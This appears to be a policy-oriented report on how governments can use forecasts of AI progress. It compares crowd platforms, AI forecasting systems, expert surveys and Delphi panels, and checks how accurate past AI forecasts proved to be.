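In April 2020, the British government launched Cosmic Bazaar, a forecasting platform for its own staff. It ranks users by accuracy and allows them to use only public information. The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) reported that civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies were answering questions such as whether China would invade Taiwan by a given date. In the platform's first year, 1,300 people from 41 departments and several allied countries made more than 10,000 forecasts, but only about 200 of them took part regularly each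 month. There were 30 to 40 questions open at a time.

The main American platform was INFER, which was open to the public and grew out of a Georgetown University project called Foretell. In February 2023, INFER and Cosmic Bazaar, which by then had 2,000 forecasters, agreed to post identical questions on science and technology, including AI, biofuels and the future of the internet. Each crowd would answer on its own site, and staff would look for disagreements and early warnings (INFER, 2023).

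This design was promising because officials and outsiders read different things and have different habits, so agreement between them would have been better evidence than agreement within one crowd. Analysts could also have investigated the questions on which the two groups disagreed. But neither government seems to have published the results, so it's unclear whether comparing the crowds provided any information that one crowd alone would not have.

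RAND took over INFER in 2024, renamed it the RAND Forecasting Initiative, and has since closed it, keeping only an archive. RAND reports that 3,433 forecasters made 200,901 forecasts over seven seasons, and that the archive shows how the crowd's forecast moved on each of 298 scored questions. The platform published another 111 questions that it never scored.

RAND ranks the forecasters in the archive by relative Brier score, which compares each person with others on the same questions. This stops people from ranking higher by answering only easy questions, but it doesn't show whether the crowd as a whole was accurate. RAND also states that a group of 50 selected forecasters consistently beat the crowd in 2024, but they could have done so even if both forecast poorly. An outsider could use the archive to calculate the crowd's Brier score and compare it with that of a simple rule, such as always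 forecasting no change.

Cosmic Bazaar's present status is less clear. In August 2024 the Cabinet Office (2024) advertised for a supplier of an off-the-shelf crowd forecasting platform for "high priority questions related to analysis and assessment". The notice doesn't mention Cosmic Bazaar, so the Cabinet Office may have been replacing it, renewing it or planning something separate. The government does not appear to have published figures on Cosmic Bazaar's accuracy.

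### AI systems against human forecasters

Language models can also make forecasts. In a typical system, a program prompts the model to search the news, estimate a probability several times and combine the results. Some systems use models from several companies so that the models are less likely to make the same mistakes.

Early claims that AI forecasting systems matched superforecasters relied on questions whose answers were already known. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), for example, describes a system that was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on past rounds of ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Testing on old questions is risky because a system may find the answers online or have learned them in training. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the system's developers estimated that 1.65% of search results leaked information about the answers.

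ForecastBench has since tested AI systems on questions whose answers nobody knew at the time. Some questions concern data series such as share prices, and others come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. A system from Cassi AI ranked above superforecasters on the questions from markets and websites, which often require judgement about one-off events.

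However, the superforecasters had last taken part in 2024. The institute compares their old scores with new AI scores through a statistical adjustment that it concedes grows less reliable over time. It planned a new round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone in 2024 and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are central to their usual method. Good Judgment has a financial interest in this argument because it sells superforecasters' work, but the experiments in the IARPA tournament support its point about teams.

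AI systems may be copying market prices rather than forecasting. ForecastBench can show a system the current market price along with the question. Good Judgment notes that the forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. In *The copier line*, the pseudonymous writer Dominus (2026) examined 527 ForecastBench entrants and found none that beat the market price after correcting for the number of tests. Superforecasters did not beat it either, so this does not prove that people are better. It suggests that an official who can look up the price of a busy market may gain little from asking either AI systems or superforecasters.

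In a more recent comparison, Metaculus gives the same questions each season to a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots, and hides the professionals' answers from the bots. The table below shows the bot team's average score per question against the professionals. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

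| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically clear win for the professionals |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

The results changed markedly between mid-2025 and spring 2026. In May 2026, *AI forecasting in 2026* still put the professionals ahead of the bots "by a large margin", based on the first four seasons. In the latest result, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) found the difference far too small to separate from luck. The best professionals still have an edge as individuals. Four of the ten beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

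The same results show that a larger crowd can be less accurate. When Wilson combined all 274 bots, their score fell from −0.3 to −12.1 because the weak bots dragged down the strong ones. The mean forecast always beats the average member's, but it can still be poor if the average member is bad. Governments that recruit thousands of forecasters need to track who is accurate and give their forecasts more weight.

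AI systems have also started to win open contests. In September 2026 they took first, second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants in the Metaculus Cup. A year earlier, a bot that Metaculus built had come 37th out of 551. Hindustan Times reports that one developer in Texas built the 2026 winner, spending less than 150 hours and about $2,000 on it. The cup is a weaker test than Metaculus's matched comparison, because the best human forecasters don't necessarily enter. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI company, compares such contests to exhibition matches.

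AI forecasts can be worth using even if they are slightly less accurate than those of the best people, because they are much cheaper and faster. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the company FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. At those prices, human forecasts for all 58 flagged signals in the scanning example would cost about $580,000, and AI forecasts a few hundred dollars. Governments have begun to buy AI forecasts. Mantic, a British forecasting company, has worked for the British government, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

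Human forecasts are also becoming harder to separate from AI forecasts, as top forecasters already use AI for research. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a 991-person experiment in which an AI assistant improved forecasters' accuracy by 24–28%. If most members of a crowd consult the same few models, their estimates will share errors, and organisers will have less reason to push the combined forecast away from 50%.

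AI systems have been tested much less on questions that look years ahead. The Metaculus Cup, for example, covers about four months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, thinks human judgement is still better over periods of years, though nobody has been able to test this rigorously.

AI systems are also weak at conditional questions, such as "if the United States relaxes its export controls, will a Chinese company release the best model by 2028?" Officials often need these forecasts to choose between policies. The Forecasting Research Institute found around late 2025 that AI systems did significantly worse on such questions than on ordinary ones, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. The institute's researchers expect gradual improvement and are preparing a new test, but in late 2026 they thought AI systems were still worse at this than top superforecasters.

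## What do surveys of AI experts tell a government?

Crowd forecasts have a good record on questions that settle within months, but a government planning for the 2040s needs forecasts that nobody can check for years. The usual alternative is to ask people who work on AI. One questionnaire sent to thousands of researchers best shows how opinion varies across a field. A panel that answers new questions every month shows whether the same people change their minds when news arrives. A ministry with one decision to make is better served by leading a small group of experts through several rounds of estimates, because they give their reasons and can correct each other.

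### The AI Impacts surveys

The research group AI Impacts ran the best-known mass survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 round, its staff wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at any of five leading AI conferences or in one journal, about 20,000 people. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" so that people worried about AI would not be especially likely to reply. The group also paid respondents, typically $50 each.

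The main question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) records that the 2016 questionnaire defined this as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as in jury service, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". Later rounds used nearly identical questions.

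Each respondent estimates how likely HLMI is by various years, and the researchers average these probabilities. The headline date is the year in which the average reaches 50%. If three respondents put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 90%, 50% and 10%, the average is 50%, even though two of them strongly disagree with that figure.

The 2016 figures below come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), and most of the 2022 and 2023 figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024). AI Impacts ran the latest round in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. The figures for that round, and the 2016 date for HLMI, come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio.

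| Round | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | about 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | about 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

### Two similar questions with answers 69 years apart

The last column of the table comes from a second question, about full automation of labour, which AI Impacts asks some respondents instead of the question about HLMI. Grace and colleagues define an occupation as fully automatable when "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour is reached when all occupations are fully automatable.

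An occupation is largely a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people (high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI) should also be able to do every occupation. Full automation of occupations should therefore arrive no later than HLMI, but respondents in 2023 put it 69 years later. Each person answered only one of the two questions, so no individual had to contradict themselves. But AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the gap is very unlikely to come from a difference between the two groups.

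The survey's definition of full automation concerns occupations that machines *could* take over, whether or not any employer lets them. Sarma and colleagues write that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability, which would explain a long delay, but the definition does not require deployment. Some respondents may have misread the definition in the same way, since the wording that Grace and colleagues give for full automation has no reminder to think about feasibility.

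The order of the questions may also matter. In 2023, 774 respondents first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then gave a date for full automation. Picturing a surgeon at work may bring to mind obstacles that the phrase "every task" does not. This explanation is a guess, and according to Portfolio the researchers are unsure why the gap is so large. The gap was still 56 years in the 2024 round.

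Smaller changes in wording also affect the answers. AI Impacts asks some people for the year in which HLMI reaches a given probability, and others for its probability by a given year. Sarma and colleagues estimate that this kind of framing shifts answers by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same. Questions about catastrophe may be even more sensitive. In a 2023 experiment by Karger and colleagues, cited by AI Impacts, people saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were almost a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. AI Impacts says that nobody seems to have repeated this result.

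Under a looser definition, some researchers say the breakthrough has already happened. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers and described artificial general intelligence as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% said it already existed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The poll was small, but it shows why officials should check how a question was worded before relying on the answer. A labour ministry that saw only the HLMI result from 2023 might plan for machines to match its whole workforce by the 2040s, while one that saw only the other result might treat this as a problem for the next century.

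### Who answers, and who does not

With a response rate of 15%, non-respondents could in principle overturn any result. In 2023, half of the respondents to one question put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 5% or more. Among everyone invited to answer, that share could be anywhere from under 8%, if every non-respondent disagreed, to over 92%, if they all agreed.

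Both extremes are unlikely, but AI Impacts has looked for signs of a smaller bias. Respondents who had barely thought about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk, 5%, as the whole sample. This is good evidence that the figure wasn't the result of people alarmed about AI replying in large numbers. Researchers with a first degree from Asia replied less often than average and expected HLMI sooner, so the forecast date might have been slightly earlier if everyone had replied.

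The results look very different when people select themselves. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard talk on the subject gave a median answer of about 50% to a similar question. Some of the difference may come from changed wording and the two years between the surveys, but a ministry that consulted only people who attend such events would get a badly distorted picture of the field's views.

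Some researchers skip the survey because they object to it. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer. He argues in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens human existence. Such objectors are probably few, since only about 15% of the people who looked at the questions in 2023 answered none.

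A bigger problem for governments is that the survey probably reaches too few people at the leading AI companies. These companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts uses to build its list, and Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the 2024 round think company employees are underrepresented. The main appeal of a survey is that it reaches people with direct knowledge, such as the employees who first test a new model, but this one increasingly reaches university researchers instead.

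The survey does show how much researchers disagree. The middle 90% of answers to the extinction question in 2023 ran from 0% to 70%, as Kauk (2026) notes in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. No single number can represent that range, and an official who consults one eminent researcher could get a very different answer from another. Asking AI systems is no substitute, because their answers vary much less. When Kauk put the same question to 241 language models, the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, so an official who consulted several chatbots might wrongly conclude that the experts broadly agree.

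### A panel that answers every month

The results of the December 2024 survey were about 21 months old when they came out. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is much faster. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and members of the public. The institute also surveys superforecasters.

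In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters when AGI would arrive, defining it as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert saw an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047.

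The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, which the experts consider 80% likely, so their answers imply a chance of roughly 40% by 2050. This forecast is much later than the 2042 date for HLMI, even though HLMI should be harder because it includes physical work. One possible reason is that LEAP includes economists, who may expect more obstacles than computer scientists do. Another is that AGI counts as having arrived only once most of a panel is persuaded, which could happen years after the technology exists.

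The groups also disagreed about when AI models will complete long software tasks, which is much easier to measure. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates the longest software tasks they can complete, measured by how long the same work takes a skilled person. Asked when a model would succeed at eight-hour tasks 80% of the time, the median expert answered 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. Experts can disagree even more among themselves. Sarma and colleagues cite a LEAP question on which a quarter of the experts answered 81% or more and another quarter 30% or less.

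The use of panel votes to settle questions has already caused confusion. An early version of a LEAP report gave a 23% probability of rapid AI progress by 2030, but the institute had asked experts what share of the panel would eventually say that a rapid scenario best matched events. It corrected the report after a reader objected, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*. The wording matters because the experts' average answer could be 23% even if all of them were certain that progress would be slow, as long as they expected 23% of their colleagues to judge it rapid.

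A panel can build a track record on short-term questions, but that record may not show whose long-term forecasts to believe. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, people who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 did about as well on questions about 2025 as people who expected it later.

### Delphi and IDEA

Unlike respondents to a mass survey, experts in a Delphi survey see each other's anonymous answers before giving their final ones, so they can learn of something they overlooked. Japan's NISTEP uses this method to rate its topics.

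MIT researchers used the Delphi survey method in late 2025 to rank the dangers of AI. Their paper, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), drew on 272 experts, who each needed two years in a relevant job or at least three substantial research contributions. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that over three rounds the experts judged 18 of 24 types of risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy.

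Officials should not simply combine these numbers, because the risk categories overlap and a single cyberattack could count under several of them. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be more than 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. With the overlap, the experts' estimates could imply a far lower chance. The study is more useful for deciding which risks to examine first. Even if governments and companies took cost-effective precautions, the experts still put five risks above 10%, including cyberattacks and the concentration of power.

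A variant called Policy Delphi aims to map disagreements instead of reducing them. In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) questioned 29 European experts about AI regulation over two rounds, asking separately how desirable and how likely each policy was. The experts liked giving citizens a larger role but doubted that it would happen. This helps a ministry decide where to focus its efforts, but the panel included very few people from industry and only 12 experts took part in both rounds.

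The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds a discussion among the experts. Each expert first studies the question and privately writes down a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best estimate. A facilitator then shows the group everyone's figures without names, and the experts discuss their evidence and how they understood the question. Afterwards each expert privately makes a second estimate, which doesn't have to match anyone else's, and the facilitator averages these second estimates.

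The discussion would probably have helped with the puzzle in the AI Impacts survey. If half of a group thought "automatable" meant "already automated", the group would have discovered the misunderstanding within minutes, whereas a mass survey averages the two readings. A government can get an answer from IDEA in days or weeks, but a group of perhaps ten people cannot represent a whole field, and a persuasive member can lead the others into the same mistake.

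### A 13-year shift in 14 months

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047. The surveys were only 14 months apart, and OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 in that time. An official in late 2023 could reasonably have concluded that AI researchers as a group had been surprised.

The wording hardly changed between the rounds, so framing does not explain the shift. The change in the survey's dates is more trustworthy than the dates themselves, because an error common to both rounds can distort the dates without hiding the change. The date for full automation also moved 48 years earlier, and a statistical test on some of the respondents suggests that this was not chance. But AI Impacts expanded its list of publication venues from two to six in 2023, so some of the shift may come from asking different people. A panel with stable membership would avoid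 this problem.

In the December 2024 survey, another 14 months later, respondents gave 2042. Another 13-year shift would have given 2034, so it would have been a mistake to expect one. Projecting such a trend also has a logical problem, because if researchers could tell that new evidence would make them choose an earlier date next year, they should choose it now. Yet the date for HLMI has moved earlier in every round since 2016, which suggests that researchers have reacted to progress too slowly. Three moves are not many, but they are a reason to suspect that the latest date is still too late.

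Sarma and colleagues are more confident in the surveys because prediction markets and models based on computing power have moved in the same direction. This agreement provides some support, but less than it seems, because traders and researchers read about the same new AI models in the same week.

For planning, the early end of the forecast may matter more than the median. Grace and colleagues report that respondents in 2023 gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027, assuming science continued undisrupted. By the formula for false alarms and misses, a government should prepare at 10% if being caught unprepared would be more than nine times as bad as preparing unnecessarily. Such a government would have had four years to prepare, and the median's move from 2060 to 2047 would have made little difference to its plans.

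## How well have past forecasts of AI and other technologies turned out?

Several sets of shorter-term AI forecasts have become checkable since 2022, though forecasts about the 2040s can't be checked yet. Forecasters have usually underestimated how well language models would do on tests and how much revenue the companies that make them would earn. They have overestimated green technology, public concern about AI and the likelihood of some dramatic scenarios.

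### Test scores that rose faster than expected

In August 2021, a research group led by Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt opened a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind, with a $5,000 prize pool for each question. Professional forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks, or standard tests, by the end of June in each of the next four years. On MATH, a set of mathematics competition problems, the best system scored 6.9% at the time. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and over 50% by 2025. The actual score in June 2022 was 50.3%, according to *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022). On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the forecasters expected 57% and the result was 68%.

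Steinhardt wondered whether the contest was at fault, since Hypermind's software limited how uncertain a forecast could be. But he had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good record that used software without that limit. Its members gave only about a 25% chance that the MATH score would exceed 50.3% by 2026.

The 50.3% came from a language model called Minerva, whose developers published on the day the question closed. If they had published a day later, the record would still have been about 7%, the forecast of 12.7% would have looked too optimistic, and an official might have concluded that AI was progressing slowly. Comparing dates is safer than comparing scores here, because a one-day delay would barely change the result. The forecasters expected a score of about 50% in 2025, and it came three years early.

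The forecasts for the other two benchmarks, which tested computer vision, were much closer than those for language models. Scores rose somewhat faster than expected on recognising actions in videos, and somewhat slower on images altered to fool the software.

Hypermind's forecasters did little better on MMLU in the second year, when the result again fell far outside their range. The June 2023 MATH score of 69.6% was within their range for that benchmark. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) ranks the Metaculus crowd and his own published forecasts above Hypermind's. In a comment on the article, one contestant wrote that he had skipped the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's score many months before the public did. The other contestants were partly forecasting when a company would publish a result it already had.

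The Forecasting Research Institute ran a broader test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part and that 38 of the questions had settled by mid-2025. The table, with figures from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

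| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

A forecast of 2.3% for an event that happens gets a Brier score of 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible. The superforecasters' errors may have come more from missing recent news than from a lack of skill. Steinhardt notes that in their first round, in about July 2022, they gave only a 5% chance that the MATH score would be above 55% in 2024. Minerva had just reached 50%, and he suspects that the AI experts did better partly because they had heard about that result in time.

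Three years later, experts were still too cautious about some tests. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its monthly panel about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33% by the time the institute published the results in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

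That result is weaker than it sounds. The benchmark's problems change over time, and GPT-5.2 might do worse on a later set. A reader also pointed out that the hard set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The median forecast amounted to about two. With so few problems, a model that solves five could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 58%. The four previous leaders had solved only one problem each, and three different problems between them. The experts' forecasts were probably too low, but it is hard to say by how much.

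### Forecasts that were closer or too high

The tournament's participants overestimated progress in two climate technologies. For 2024, experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to remove 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 320,000, but the machines removed about 10,000. One possible reason for the contrast with AI is that a software company can sell a better model to everyone at once, while an energy company has to build each plant.

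People who follow AI closely have made better forecasts of test scores. The newsletter AI Digest asked its readers and followers for predictions about the end of 2025, and 421 people replied. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

| Measure | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning problems (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
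| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software faults | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench: hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

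The forecasters had some help because, at around the same time, OpenAI announced a model called o3 that raised the best FrontierMath score to 24% and the best SWE-bench score to 72%. Even so, their forecasts for the five benchmarks were not consistently too low, and two were almost exact.

The respondents did much worse on revenue. The starting figure was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but Epoch AI estimates that a correct one would have raised forecasts only to about $19 billion. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew almost fivefold. They were hardly sceptical about AI, since half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030.

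### AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over programming at a leading company in early 2027 and becomes far more capable than people by the end of that year. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. Its timing roughly matched lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when they started writing.

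The group graded the scenario's 2025 predictions in February 2026. For each number, it estimated how fast reality was moving compared with the scenario, so that 100% means on schedule. Its overall figure in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) is about 65%. Three examples show how much the pace varied:

- The scenario had the best SWE-bench score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, less than a fifth of the expected gain.
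- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion in the scenario.
- The scenario had the leading company worth $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI reached that value in October.

The overall figure depends heavily on how the group combined the predictions. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. Counting every prediction equally would give an average of 75% or a median of 84%, but the group preferred to average by category so that computing power would not dominate. The group also found an error in its published graph of how long the coding tasks AI can complete are. Progress was at 66% of the pace in that graph, but at 104% of the pace in a central run of the corrected model. A government judging the forecast as published should use the 66% figure.

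In August, the same group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimate to 70–90%. But the group had dropped older predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so the increase alone does not show that progress had accelerated. Some of the scenario's political events had also not happened. In the scenario, the Chinese government was merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but the group saw no sign of this.

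By November they thought that real progress was ahead of the scenario in one respect. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI itself caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. If that is right, the speed-up from AI is five months ahead of the scenario, according to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The estimate is very uncertain, and METR considers anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace plausible.

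However, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI completes far shorter tasks in real work than *AI 2027* projected. He finds that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October 2026. Naam and METR measure different things at different companies, so both could be right. AI could speed up research a great deal by doing many short tasks, even if it failed at long ones.

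### Experts, superforecasters and simple rules

Across all 38 settled questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, although experts did better on AI. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and continuing the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot. The Forecasting Research Institute found weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

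The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. They are much less useful for predicting sudden advances. In August 2021, the no-change rule would have given a forecast of 6.9% on MATH for June 2022, even less accurate than Hypermind's 12.7%. A government could still use such rules as a quick check on crowd forecasts. If a forecast differs from the trend, officials can ask what the forecasters know that isn't reflected in the trend.

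Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress, and the results also favour the people who build AI. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that a reader would have done well by taking the leaders' predictions for the next six months and expecting them to come true in six to 18 months.

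This suggests that company leaders' forecasts are not only hype, but it covers one period of fast progress, when anyone who always predicts rapid change will look skilled. Some bold claims also failed. Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* judges this mostly false, but notes that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to assess.

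### Does accuracy fall with distance?

There is little evidence on how accuracy changes when people forecast AI several years ahead, but there is a simple reason to expect larger errors. If a quantity grows at a rate *g* each year and a forecaster assumes a rate *f*, then after *t* years the result differs from the forecast by a factor of

((1 + *g*) / (1 + *f*))*ᵗ*.

In a well-known 2020 forecast, the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated when transformative AI would arrive from the computing power it might need. A later review by the blogger Scott Alexander, quoted in a reader comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that she came close on spending and on the price of computing power. But she assumed that AI software would become 30% more efficient each year, and the true figure was about 200%. At those rates, the software would be 2.3 times as efficient as forecast after one year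 and 65 times as efficient after five. Cotra had warned that she was least sure about her estimate of software efficiency.

Detailed forecasts several years ahead can still be useful. In 2021 Kokotajlo forecast how AI would develop up to 2026, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he got nearly everything right. His errors were mostly in dates. He expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not come. The record is impressive, but the person who assessed it was a co-author of *AI 2027*, and he chose a forecast that was already famous for its success. Readers are less likely to hear about the 2021 forecasts that failed.

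Whether forecasts are less accurate when they look further ahead also depends on how one scores them. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel split over whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more and a quarter put it at 30% or less, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). In November 2026, the blogger Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is on the list. If the proof holds up, a forecast of 81% gets a Brier score of 0.04 and a forecast of 30% gets 0.49, where lower is better.

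But a deadline 15 years away makes a forecast easier to get right and less useful as a warning. The expert who gave 81% never said that the breakthrough might be only a year away. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve such a problem in 2025. None did, so his forecast scores 0.36, although he was much nearer the reported date.

Forecasters also keep changing their long-range forecasts. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts for AGI, as Metaculus defines it, have moved from about 50 years away to about five. The AI Futures Project moved its dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. In August 2026 Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace a company's entire research staff before 2029. By November he and his co-authors all thought this would probably happen in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slowed down.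 Revising a forecast when evidence arrives is good practice, but officials cannot base a ten-year plan on a date that moves this much in three months.

Short-term forecasts can also go out of date quickly. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes its author's mid-January forecast of how long a software task AI would be able to complete by the end of the year. By early March, the forecast already looked too low.

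More evidence on the accuracy of long-range forecasts will come in 2030, when the next large group of questions from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament settles. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. So far, the Forecasting Research Institute has found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions and their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100.

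### Why several misses may count as one

The superforecasters gave probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3% to the four AI outcomes in the tournament. If the outcomes were independent, these forecasts would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening. All four happening would then be overwhelming evidence that superforecasters misunderstand AI.

But the four outcomes were not independent, because better language models would raise all four scores. In the extreme case, unexpectedly fast progress in language models could have caused all four outcomes. The chance of all four could then be as high as that of the least likely one, 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. That is still a bad miss, but a good forecaster will have a few like it over a long career.

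Statisticians have a formula for this. If *n* forecasting errors have an average correlation of *r* with each other, they carry about as much information about a forecaster's usual bias as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent errors. With four errors and a correlation of 0.8, the answer is 1.2. Adding 20 more language benchmarks with the same correlation would not even raise it to 1.3.

Forecasters underestimated progress on MATH in 2022 and on LiveCodeBench Pro in late 2025, and mostly different people made the two errors. Together with the steady movement of expert surveys towards earlier dates, these errors suggest that forecasters who do not specialise in AI, and many who do, tend to underestimate progress. Yet AI Digest's respondents were about right on benchmarks in 2025, and *AI 2027* overestimated progress. Moving every AI forecast several years earlier would therefore correct some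 of them and make others worse.

### When a wrong date matters

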